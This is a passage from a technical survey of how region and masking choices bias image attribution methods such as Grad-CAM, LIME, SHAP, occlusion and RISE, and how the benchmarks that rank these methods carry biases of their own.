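Even a correct score for a position in a feature map can end up on the wrong pixels. Enlarging the map puts each score on the pixels directly beneath its position, but the position's receptive field is usually much larger. In the masked VGG16, the fifth row of the last feature maps lies over pixel rows 65 to 80 but depends on pixels as far down as row 170. This is why HiResCAM's blank area is larger than the dead zone.

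Mucsányi and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the Grad-CAM map assigns no importance to the pixel responsible for the prediction. The shape of the receptive field can also appear in the map. For example, DeepLab, which labels every pixel in an image, has gaps in its receptive fields, so its activation maps can show a checkerboard pattern even when the image contains a single object.

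The size of this error depends on the network's depth. *FAME* (2026) finds that in IResNet34, a shallower face recognition network, each position in the feature map contains information from a relatively fixed local area. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, positions at the top of the feature map contain information from the middle of the face. An enlarged Grad-CAM map could then highlight the forehead when the network had used the eyes or nose.

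*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each position's score over the image in a bell shape that approximates the position's receptive field. This gives some credit to distant pixels that the position depends on, but blurs the map. *FeatUp* (2024) instead increases the resolution of the features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the map, because coarse maps cannot resolve small objects.

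### Small and irregular regions

Coarse maps are a particular problem in medicine, where the important region may be small. One study tested seven attribution methods on chest X-rays with DenseNet-121, and three of them also with ResNet-152 and Inception-v4. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally located disease best, but its overlap with radiologists' outlines was still lower than that of a second group of radiologists, by 24% on average and by 76% for lung lesions.

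Overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, was higher for large findings and lower for elongated or irregular ones. In a linear fit, overlap was 0.57 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least elongated.

Part of the effect of size comes from how overlap is measured. Enlarging a 14 by 14 map to fit an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels makes each cell about 143 pixels wide. If a finding fills one cell and the highlighted area extends one cell too far on every side, the overlap is 1/9, or 11%. The same error around a finding of six by six cells gives an overlap of 36/64, or 56%.

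A poor overlap may also mean that the network relied on something other than the disease.

### Maps for competing categories

Grad-CAM maps for two categories can also look almost the same, and how often this happens depends on the network and the layer. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for a network's top two predictions on the same photograph, using up to 1,000 photographs per network. They measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. "Yes" in the table means that the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

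| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-L | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DenseNet seems to separate the categories best, but the advantage largely disappears at the normalisation layer just before pooling. Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) are active per category. But this convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier. Its Grad-CAM maps may differ more between categories because they leave out most of the evidence.

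Grad-CAM maps for a network's top two predictions can overlap heavily without being wrong. The two predictions are often similar animals, such as two species of bird, and the same bird in the photograph supports both. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last feature maps correctly shows which positions raised each score, so similar Grad-CAM maps there mean that both scores depend on the same positions.

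CASE has a narrower purpose, because it favours features that distinguish the category being explained from those the network most often confuses with it. It averages the gradients of those other categories and removes the part of the explained category's gradient that points in the same direction. Its success in this test is therefore partly built into the method. Hiding CASE's top pixels reduced confidence about as much as hiding Grad-CAM's on all four networks, and LayerCAM and Score-CAM did better than CASE on VGG.

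### Which tokens to use in a transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so to apply Grad-CAM, analysts have to arrange its patch tokens in a grid and treat each number in a token as a channel. Because of attention, each token in the later layers contains information from many others, so a high score for a token in the corner does not necessarily mean that the network used the pixels there.

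In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token, an extra token added to the patch tokens. At the last layer's output, the gradient for every patch token is therefore zero, and averaging these gradients gives a blank map. Some versions of Grad-CAM instead take the weights from the class token and apply them to the patch tokens. At the last layer's output, the resulting map highlights patch tokens that the classifier does not use.

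In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible ways to compute a Grad-CAM map for the common model ViT-B/16, depending on the layer, the type of activation and the source of the weights. In their examples, some maps highlight a dog and others highlight its surroundings. They also examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. About 58% cited only versions designed for convolutional networks, and about 15% justified their adaptation or cited earlier work on transformers. When a paper does not specify which version it used, readers cannot tell whether a highlighted background comes from the network or from the way the map was computed.

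### Background tokens with large activations

Some patch tokens also have unusually large activations. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, about 2% of the tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm. These tokens tended to appear where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a plain background.

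These high-norm tokens contained little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. A simple classifier identified the position of 22.8% of high-norm tokens and 41.7% of ordinary ones. Given a single token from a photograph of an aircraft, a classifier named the type of aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time with a high-norm token and 17.1% of the time with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

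Grad-CAM could therefore highlight a patch of sky because that patch's token contains information about the aeroplane. If the later layers use the token, Grad-CAM is right to credit it, but wrong to credit the sky pixels at that position.

A large norm does not guarantee a high score. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\alpha$ the list of channel weights, its score before the final ReLU is

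$$\alpha \cdot t_i = \|\alpha\|\,\|t_i\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A token ten times longer than the others gets no credit if it is at right angles to the weights, and a negative score if it points away from them.

Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, compare two networks that are not transformers. VMamba scans the image in four directions instead of using attention, and MambaOut uses convolutions. Both end in global average pooling. In their example images, VMamba's largest activations were often in the background, but Grad-CAM still highlighted the object. In MambaOut, the largest activations and the Grad-CAM highlights were both on the object. When Yu and Park scaled all tokens to the same length and classified images from one token at a time, average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut. VMamba therefore keeps more of the information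 about the category in the direction of its tokens than MambaOut does.

Darcet and colleagues proposed training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, which it can use for storage instead of the patches. This removed the high-norm patch tokens in all three kinds of transformer they trained. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the large activations to particular neurons and removes them by editing those neurons' outputs, without retraining.

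The problem varies between networks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports high-norm tokens in small models as well as large ones, but not in the original DINO. In Swin, these tokens formed clusters that followed the content of the image. In PVT-b2, a classifier correctly identified the position of every high-norm token, possibly because these tokens always occur in the same place. That could produce a fixed region bias in the maps.

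Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause of the large activations an open question. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) cites one explanation, that the softmax in attention makes a few tokens receive a disproportionate share of the attention.

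## How do masks and superpixels bias LIME, SHAP and occlusion?

Perturbation methods avoid Grad-CAM's averaging problem because they use neither gradients nor feature maps. But they measure a region's contribution by hiding it, and whatever covers the region may itself change the network's output. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

LIME, occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP (a common form of sampled SHAP) all divide the image into regions, hide some of them, run the network on the result and turn the outputs into scores.

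Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out LIME's default version. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels. LIME then makes 1,000 copies of the image, hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, and fills it with its own average colour. Let $y_i$ be the network's output for copy $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if region $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 if not. The scores are the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

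$$\sum_i \pi_i\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2,\qquad \pi_i=\exp\left(\frac{-(1-\sqrt{1-h_i})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of regions hidden in copy $i$, and $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. A copy with half its regions hidden has a weight of 0.50, and one with 90% hidden has a weight of 0.02. The penalty $\lambda$ has little effect with this many copies.

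KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression without the penalty and with different weights. For a mask that leaves $k$ of $d$ regions visible, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* gives the weight

$$\pi=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

which makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every mask. With 50 regions, the masks that leave exactly one region visible have a total weight of 1, and those that leave 25 visible have a total of 0.08. KernelSHAP therefore relies heavily on nearly blank images, which look least like the training data, while LIME almost ignores them.

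### When the mask changes the score

Suppose a photograph has three regions: a dog's head, its body and the sky. The score for "dog" is 9, of which the head contributes 6, the body 3 and the sky nothing. Suppose the score also drops by 3 whenever a mask covers any part of the image. Masking the sky then lowers the score to 6, masking the head lowers it to 0, and masking everything lowers it to −3.

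| Reaction to the mask | Method | Head | Body | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Any mask costs 3 points | Occlusion | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Any mask costs 3 points | KernelSHAP | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Any mask costs 3 points | LIME with equal weights | 6.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| A mask over the head adds 4 points | All three | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Occlusion compares each masked image with the complete one, so it assigns the full 3 points to every region, and the sky gets 17% of the total credit. KernelSHAP divides the 3 points equally among the regions. In the last row, the mask looks enough like a dog's head to raise the score, so the head appears to matter less than the body.

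In real networks, masking can make attribution give the hidden region too little or too much credit. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered objects with masks cut to their exact outline and ran ResNet-50 on the masked images. They then cut each mask into four pieces and swapped the pieces between opposite corners. The comparison showed that the outline helped the network name some hidden objects, such as sunglasses and obelisks, so attribution would give these objects too little credit. Black masks also led the network to classify prairie grouse as black grouse, which would give the hidden region too much credit for "prairie grouse".

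### ResNets and transformers with missing patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this reaction on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

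They used three measures. The first is class entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of images that the network assigns to category $c$. It is 6.9 if the network predicts all 1,000 categories equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same category. The second is the share of predictions that stay the same. The third uses the word database WordNet to score how close in meaning the new category is to the old one when a prediction changes.

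ResNet-50 did badly on all three. With half the patches black, its predictions were concentrated in a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the content. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the categories and often did not change. When they did, they tended to move to a related category.

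Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this in ResNet-50. When patches were masked in random order, its class entropy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 2.6 with black patches and 3.3 with grey ones. An entropy of 2.6 is equivalent to 13 equally common categories. Average accuracy with black patches was 18% in random order but 34% when the most salient patches were masked first. Scattered patches reduced accuracy more than a solid block over the object because they resemble a maze. LIME and KernelSHAP also hide scattered regions, so their masks can have the same effect.

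The pattern held for ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16, and for average-colour and random-colour fills. It was weaker with very large patches.

Comparing ViT-S with deleted tokens to ResNet-50 with blacked-out pixels changes both the network and how parts of the image are hidden, so Jain and colleagues also ran ViT-S on blacked-out images. It still did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures, but not as well as with deleted tokens. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

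Transformers can still react to plain colour. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) found that uniformly coloured images seemed to be uninformative for ResNet-101, while a uniform background often seemed to serve as evidence for particular categories in ViT-B/16. The best fill for masked regions can therefore depend on both the network and the pattern of the mask.

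Retraining can also reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues removed half the patches during training, ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved almost as before. But the retrained ResNet is a different network, so its attribution maps may not describe the original.

### Why a transformer can skip a region

A 3 by 3 filter needs nine numbers at every position, so a masked region must still contain some value. Almost any value creates an edge where the region meets the rest of the image. Filters that detect edges respond to it, and the band of affected values widens with each layer, as it does with zero padding at the image border.

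Attention works on any number of tokens. If a token gives three others weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the third changes the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375, which still add up to 1. The remaining tokens keep their position information. But only whole patches can be deleted, so Jain and colleagues delete a token if a superpixel covers any part of its patch, which also hides pixels outside the superpixel.

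Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a way to hide parts of an image from a convolutional network. Before each layer, it fills a thin strip just inside the masked region with averages of the neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge. It tracks which outputs depend on visible pixels and discards the rest, so global average pooling covers only the remaining positions. With half of the patches masked, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70%. However, using layer masking with LIME requires access to every layer, which LIME does not normally need.

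### The effect on LIME maps

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight mask colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, maps made with two different colours agreed hardly more than two random maps would. On ViT-S, masking deleted tokens instead of colouring patches, so the maps agreed perfectly. Because no colour was involved, this agreement is not evidence that the maps are correct.

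They also hid the top patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the network's own LIME map did no better than a random map or one made for ViT-S. The network's own map did best on ViT-S, and also on ResNet-50 after retraining. Because this test also hides regions, a good map for the original ResNet-50 may have scored no better than a random one.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared LIME's scores with the object's outline on 512 photographs, again with ResNet-50. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match. The table also shows the network's average accuracy as they removed random regions.

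| Way of hiding | Accuracy, quickshift | Accuracy, squares | LIME similarity, quickshift | LIME similarity, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Grey | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Layer masking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

With black squares, the LIME map has almost no relation to the object. Superpixels improve the map because their masks look less like a maze. A perfect map might not score 1, because the network may have used the background in some photographs. However, that cannot explain differences between masks on the same network and images.

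### What superpixels do to the scores

Even if the network ignores the mask, the choice of regions affects the map. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for a linear model with pixel weights $w_u$, LIME's score for superpixel $J$ approaches

$$\beta_J=\sum_{u\in J}w_u\,(x_u-r_u),$$

where $x_u$ is the pixel's value and $r_u$ its replacement. LIME then gives this one score to every pixel in the superpixel.

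A large region can therefore score higher than a small detail whose pixels matter more. Suppose a 20-pixel mark contributes 1 point and lies in a superpixel of 2,000 pixels, the rest of which contribute nothing. The whole superpixel gets a score of 1, and the map does not show where in it the mark is. A background superpixel of 10,000 pixels that contribute 0.0002 each gets a score of 2, although each pixel of the mark matters 250 times as much.

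By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour. If the model gives every pixel in the superpixel the same weight, the differences from the average cancel out, so the superpixel scores exactly zero however much the output depends on its colour. Integrated gradients has a milder form of this bias, giving little attribution to pixels close to its baseline.

An object can also lose credit when it spans several superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright. With a black fill and nearly equal weights, a shape that touches $p$ superpixels gives each of them a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$. If it touches one superpixel, that superpixel gets about 1, and even a sliver of the shape in a second superpixel halves that score. If it touches eight, each gets about 1/128, so their scores add up to only about 1/16.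 All eight are visible in about one of 256 random masks, or about four of LIME's 1,000 copies.

Deep networks are more complex than linear models or simple shape detectors, so the two researchers tested how far the linear formula carries over to them. They summed integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 for a 12-layer network similar to VGG. On ImageNet it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet-121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where chance would give 0.05. The biases of the linear case are therefore likely to persist in these networks, but less predictably.

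LIME's explanations also depend on the segmentation algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four algorithms and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly between them. Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with areas marked by people, and compact watershed agreed most. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise can produce superpixels of very different sizes and so change which areas LIME highlights.

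### Sliding patches and random masks

Occlusion slides a square over the image and RISE covers it with random blobs, so neither method needs segmentation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compared the two on ImageNet. The occlusion patch was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time. To make each RISE mask, they switched each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

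Occlusion hides one place at a time, so it misses evidence that appears twice. If either of two dogs is enough for the prediction, hiding one barely changes the score, so both get almost no credit. Occlusion can also treat the border differently from the centre, because with these settings 64 patch positions cover a central pixel but only one covers a corner pixel. Adding up the score drops over all positions would strongly favour the centre. Averaging them removes this bias but leaves the corner's score dependent on a single run.

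RISE hides about half the image each time, so both dogs sometimes disappear together. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S_u=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x\odot M)\mid M_u=1\bigr],$$

where $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. In the dog example without a reaction to the mask, the head gets 7.5, the body 6 and the sky 4.5. The sky's score is the average output over all masks, so zero credit does not appear as zero on a RISE map.

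LIME with equal weights returns twice the difference from that average, or 6, 3 and 0. If both methods hid the same regions in the same way, they would rank those regions in the same order. But RISE's shifting blobs can separate places that LIME puts in one superpixel. RISE did better than occlusion and LIME on both networks when Petsiuk and colleagues added or deleted pixels in order of importance. Its maps sometimes had background noise, partly because RISE samples only some of the possible masks.

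RISE fades hidden areas to black, so it can still favour bright regions over dark ones. The soft edges of its masks avoid the sharp outlines that other masks create, but they don't remove the effect of large black areas.

### Black, average, blurred and realistic fills

As with baselines, filling masked regions with black favours bright regions, and filling them with average grey gives grey objects too little weight, though grey disturbs ResNet-50 less than black does. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour favours textured and high-contrast regions over uniformly coloured ones.

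Masking with blur biases explanations towards fine detail, because coarse shapes survive the blur. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the category of many photographs after blurring them completely. Blur reduced but did not remove ResNet-50's missingness bias, and part of the reduction may come from information that the blur failed to hide. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can usually fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

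Inpainting replaces the hidden region with plausible content from a generative model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) combined inpainting with LIME to create LIME-G. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced LIME-G's inpainting model, DeepFill, with the newer LaMa and called the result LILI.

In a test on a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of eight simple fill colours, but LILI, which fills masked regions using the inpainting model LaMa, did. However, LaMa sometimes painted the hidden object back. Superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object visible, and LaMa used that rim to restore three rose hips that the mask was meant to remove. Widening the mask by a few pixels prevented this.

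The table compares the methods on InceptionV3, with masks widened by 5 pixels for the inpainting methods where this applied. Realism is the distance between InceptionV3's features for real and masked images, so lower scores mean more realistic images. Stability is the agreement between ten runs on the same photograph, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Realism | Stability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
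| LIME, average colour | 30.5 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G, DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LILI, LaMa | 6.7 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

DeepFill's images were further from real photographs than LIME's flat patches, so an inpainting model does not guarantee realistic images. LILI also had the best average on a score that is higher when a map picks out a small crop that the network still recognises. The lead was small compared with the variation between images and largest with masks widened by 3 pixels. Wider masks hide the remains of a removed region better, but they also cover neighbouring regions, which then share responsibility for any change in the network's output.

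### Correcting the outputs instead

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the network's outputs rather than changing the masks. Its method, MCal, applies a linear correction, $Ws+b$, to the list of raw category scores $s$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected scores for a masked input predict the category the network gave the complete input.

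They measured the bias with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_c q_c\ln(q_c/p_c)$, where $q_c$ and $p_c$ are the shares of masked and complete inputs that the network assigns to category $c$. If the network splits complete inputs equally between two categories but splits masked inputs 78% to 22%, the divergence is about 0.17.

The results differ between networks:

- On brain scans, black patches pushed ViT-B/16 towards "healthy" even when the tumour stayed visible. Retraining on masked scans worked best there and reduced the bias to 0.0007. On one of the three sets of medical images, the bias was 0.170 without correction, 0.150 when attention skipped the hidden patches, 0.097 with an average-colour fill and 0.009 with MCal.
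- The language model Llama 3.1 8B still had a bias of 0.170 and 0.152 on two sets of medical questions after retraining.
- XGBoost, which combines decision trees, has built-in handling for missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two of three medical tables.

MCal also improved LIME and SHAP maps on the brain scans, in a test of whether the top-ranked patches alone preserve the network's confidence. But a low divergence does not guarantee a correct map, because the divergence only compares how often each category occurs. LIME's scores and Shapley values are both linear in the output they explain. If that output is a raw category score, a single correction adds the same $b$ to every masked and unmasked image. This constant drops out of the credits, so $b$ could not remove the 3-point penalty in the dog example. Only $W$ affects the map, by mixing in the maps for other categories.

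Sridhar and colleagues also fitted a separate correction for each share of hidden regions, which could add the 3 points back to masked images only. The training target is still the original category even when the mask hides the tumour itself, so the correction may also cancel part of a real effect.

### Does realistic infill answer a different question?

The main argument for realistic infill is that it can keep masked images close to the training data. The objection is that the attribution scores then depend on how well the visible pixels predict the hidden ones, as well as on what the network uses.

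Suppose the score is 1 if a dog's head is visible and 0 if not, and the network ignores the body. If hidden parts are filled with grey, the head gets all the credit. A good inpainting model that is shown only the body will paint a head onto it, so the score stays at 1. If both parts are hidden, it paints an empty lawn and the score is 0. The head and body then each get a Shapley value of one half, even though the network never uses the body. Inpainting could give credit to the dead zone of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network in the same way.

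Sarpong and Commey call these two meanings of absence the marginal and the conditional value function. The marginal version fills in hidden parts without regard to the visible ones, while the conditional version uses only content that fits the visible parts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines SHAP by the conditional version but then, to make the calculation feasible, assumes that the parts are independent. An inpainting model that restores the dog's head is therefore closer to SHAP's original definition than a grey patch is, even though the grey patch better shows which part this network uses.

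Infill can also help answer the narrower question if it deliberately removes the object. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. If the inpainting model changes nothing else and the classifier's "disease" score drops, the lesion mattered to the prediction.

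## Do the tests used to rank attribution methods have region biases of their own?

Missingness bias can distort the ranking of attribution methods as well as their maps, because many of the tests used to rank them also hide parts of the image. Other tests give a map a higher score for overlapping the object, which favours any method that always highlights the middle of the picture.

### Insertion and deletion

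The deletion test removes pixels in order of credit, highest first, and scores the map by the area under the network's confidence curve, where lower is better. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a higher score is better. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) point out in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* that both tests assume that pixels act independently and that an image with some pixels set to zero still resembles a real one.

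Even if a network did not react to the mask itself, the fill colour could hide a method's bias. The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-x_2)$ from the discussion of baselines has a high output only when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and its output at $(1,0)$ is 1. The table gives the deletion score for each order of removal.

| Fill colour | Bright pixel removed first | Dark pixel removed first |
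|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A deletion test that replaces pixels with black does not change pixels that are already black, so the map that scores best gives them no attribution. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives them none. A deletion test whose fill matches the method's baseline therefore cannot detect that the method gives too little attribution to dark pixels.

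The shape of the highlighted area matters too. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a 2026 computer vision workshop. They tested the methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. The paper's supplement gives the ImageNet scores below. Guided integrated gradients chooses its path according to the size of the gradient, while the random-direction version follows random paths as a deliberately weak comparison.

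| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT-Base, insertion | ViT-Base, deletion | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Random-direction integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score, behind even the weak comparison. Its maps consist of broad patches, so insertion quickly reveals a whole object. Deletion with a speckled map leaves scattered holes in the image, which Balasubramanian and Feizi found disrupt ResNet-50's predictions more than a solid block does. A speckled map can therefore get a good deletion score without identifying the important pixels. The type of network does not fully predict this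 effect, since CLIP shows the same pattern as ResNet-50 and ViT-Base does not.

### Confident networks and cautious ones

Nourelahi and colleagues also examined whether insertion and deletion allow a fair comparison between networks. They ran nine methods on 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Five designs, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, each came in an ordinary version and a robust version trained on images altered to fool it. The other two networks were ResNet-50s trained on both ordinary and altered images.

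The ordinary networks scored better on insertion and the robust ones on deletion, whichever family of methods produced the maps, probably because the networks differ in confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. If deletion reduced confidence by the same proportion at each step in both, and the area under each curve were 30% of the starting confidence, the scores would be 0.27 and 0.17. Lower deletion scores are better, so the robust network would appear to have better maps even though the maps were equally good. Insertion would favour the ordinary network, because higher insertion scores are better.

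Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence. AlexNet did best of the five designs on deletion but worst on two tests based on the object's location. ResNet-50 did best on average but was among the worst on deletion.

Comparing methods on the same network avoids this problem. When scores were averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the three best methods on each of the study's four measures.

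### Overlap with the object

The pointing game counts a map as correct if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A stricter test draws a second box around the map's bright area and requires the two boxes to overlap by more than 50%.

Nourelahi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a plain bell-shaped blob in the middle of the image, made without using the network or the picture, passes the stricter test on about 52% of ImageNet photographs. When one box lies inside the other, their overlap is the smaller area divided by the larger. A fixed central square covering 40% of the image therefore passes for any centred square object that covers between 20% and 80% of the image.

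To make the test harder, the team dropped photographs in which the object's box covered more than half the image. But a smaller fixed central square, covering 25% of the image, would still pass the test whenever the object was a centred square covering between 12.5% and 50%. On the remaining photographs, Grad-CAM passed 62% of the time, the plain gradient 47% and integrated gradients 45%. The blob's 52% comes from a different selection of photographs, so we can't tell from these numbers whether it would beat the last two methods. Still, scores near 50% probably need to be compared with that of a fixed central map.

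### Grids of photographs

Joining several photographs into one image removes the advantage of the centre. The grid pointing game, like the test used for DAVE, takes a 2 by 2 grid of photographs from different categories and measures the share of positive credit in the right cell:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the cell with the category being explained and $A^+(p)$ is the positive credit of pixel $p$. If the target appears in every cell equally often, any fixed map, however lopsided, scores 25% on average, the same as an even map, because the four cells' shares of the credit add up to 1.

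The test assumes that only the dog's cell contains evidence for "dog", but a wolf in another cell may also raise the score for "dog". *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) solves this problem with a test called DiFull. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier, so the other three cells cannot affect the output. Like Taimeskhanov and colleagues' dead zone, this creates regions that should receive exactly zero attribution, but it needs no retraining. The top left and bottom right cells show the same category, which exposes methods that highlight every dog whether or not the network used it.

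DiPart, a milder version, keeps the separate classifiers but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid, so neighbouring photographs can have some influence near the borders between cells. Its results were similar to DiFull's.

Rao and colleagues ran these tests on VGG19, ResNet-152 and five other convolutional networks. They also applied each method at several depths, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network while integrated gradients explains all of it. The table summarises the main pattern.

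| Method | Ordinary grid, scored at the input | Ordinary grid, scored at the last convolutional layer | DiFull, at the method's usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Near perfect |
| LRP with z-plus | Good | Good | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Credits both copies of the category |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

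Much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over integrated gradients therefore comes from the layer where researchers usually apply it. Grad-CAM failed on DiFull because it averages the gradient over positions, as in the dead-zone experiments. Layer-CAM, which does not average, avoided this failure. Occlusion also did well on DiFull, since covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output.

Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks for RISE, which makes its background noise worse. Nourelahi and colleagues used 8,000, which may partly explain why RISE did so well in their study and so badly in Rao and colleagues' study.

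### Why blurring a map can raise its score

Integrated gradients and gradient times input score near chance at the input partly because the test ignores negative credit. Suppose the right cell contains credits of +10 and −8, and each of the other three cells contains +9 and −9. The right cell has 10 of the 37 units of positive credit, or 27%, although it is the only cell with nonzero net credit. Blurring the map enough to cancel neighbouring credits before scoring would leave all the remaining credit in the right cell.

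Rao and colleagues tested this with a Gaussian blur. On VGG19, integrated gradients with the widest blur beat Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid, even though it explained the whole network and Grad-CAM explained only the end of it. The blur also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images from 0.3 to 0.78. The blur was 257 pixels wide and each grid cell was only 224, so a map blurred this much can pick out the right animal but can't show which part of it mattered.

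The gain from blurring depended on the network. On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres a layer's values around zero and so makes their signs nearly arbitrary. Part of the evidence for a category then lies in the layer's constants, which gradient times input leaves out. They checked this on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, where a wider blur also brought no systematic improvement.

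### LRP on the grid

LRP did best overall, but only with some of its rules. Rao and colleagues tried the gamma rule with values of $\gamma$ from zero to the z-plus limit. With values up to 0.01, LRP placed credit badly, especially at the input. With values of 0.1 and above, it did well at every depth on both VGG19 and ResNet-152.

They attribute this to the signs of the credits. The last layers already place positive credit in the right cell, and a rule that ignores negative contributions keeps that credit positive back to the input. The high score therefore depends mostly on the last layers and leaves out negative evidence from earlier layers.

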